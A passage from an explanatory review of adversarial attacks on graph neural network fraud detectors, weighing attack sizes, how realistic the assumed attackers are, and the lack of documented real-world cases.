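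On GossipCop-S, replacing MonTi's links with random ones still produced 75 to 80 per cent of the increase in missed fraud, so much of the damage did not depend on choosing links carefully. The attacks were also large relative to their targets. The average attack on this graph added 52 articles with about 2,360 links, for an average of about 12 target articles. On YelpChi, the average attack added about 25 reviews with 2,120 links to protect an average of five fake reviews.

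Someone who posts a fake review cannot choose its links so freely. In YelpChi, two reviews are linked if they have the same author, or if they cover the same product and either have the same rating or date from the same month. A new review would therefore be linked to every review that meets any of these conditions, including some that might not help the attacker. Choi and colleagues changed the graph directly, whereas Venturi and colleagues only added links that an attacker could create by sending traffic.

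Choi and colleagues also warn that large groups are especially dangerous. On GossipCop-S, PC-GNN's miss rate rose from 54 to 62 per cent for groups whose combined neighbourhood, including the targets, had at most ten nodes, and from 61 to 98 per cent for groups whose neighbourhood had more than 1,000. But the budget formula allowed only one new node for each small group and many more for large groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

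### From recorded data to working systems

All these experiments used recorded data, which does not change in response to an attack. In a working plant, sensor readings often feed the systems that control pumps and valves. Altering those readings could change the physical process, and therefore the protected sensor's true reading, which might make the attack stronger, weaker or easier to notice. The experiments also left out the staff who might investigate a sudden run of alarms or new accounts.

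Some studies assume an attacker more powerful than any real one. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, tested money-laundering detectors against an attacker who knows the model, its weights and the true labels, and can redirect any payment to a different recipient. A real launderer can redirect payments from his own accounts, but not those between strangers. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues acknowledge that real criminals may lack the knowledge and control they assume, and present the results as a worst case.

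Banks combine GNNs with other machine-learning models to find patterns that suggest fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them*. A limited news search found no documented case of an indirect attack on a deployed GNN. Criminals do change the graphs that such systems analyse, for example by routing money through intermediary accounts, or by connecting with legitimate users to look less suspicious. These tactics predate GNNs or work against other detectors too, so they don't show that anyone has deliberately exploited message passing.

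The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because banks have little reason to publish how a fraud got past their detectors. An investigator who finds a misclassified account may also never check whether a change at a neighbouring account caused the error.
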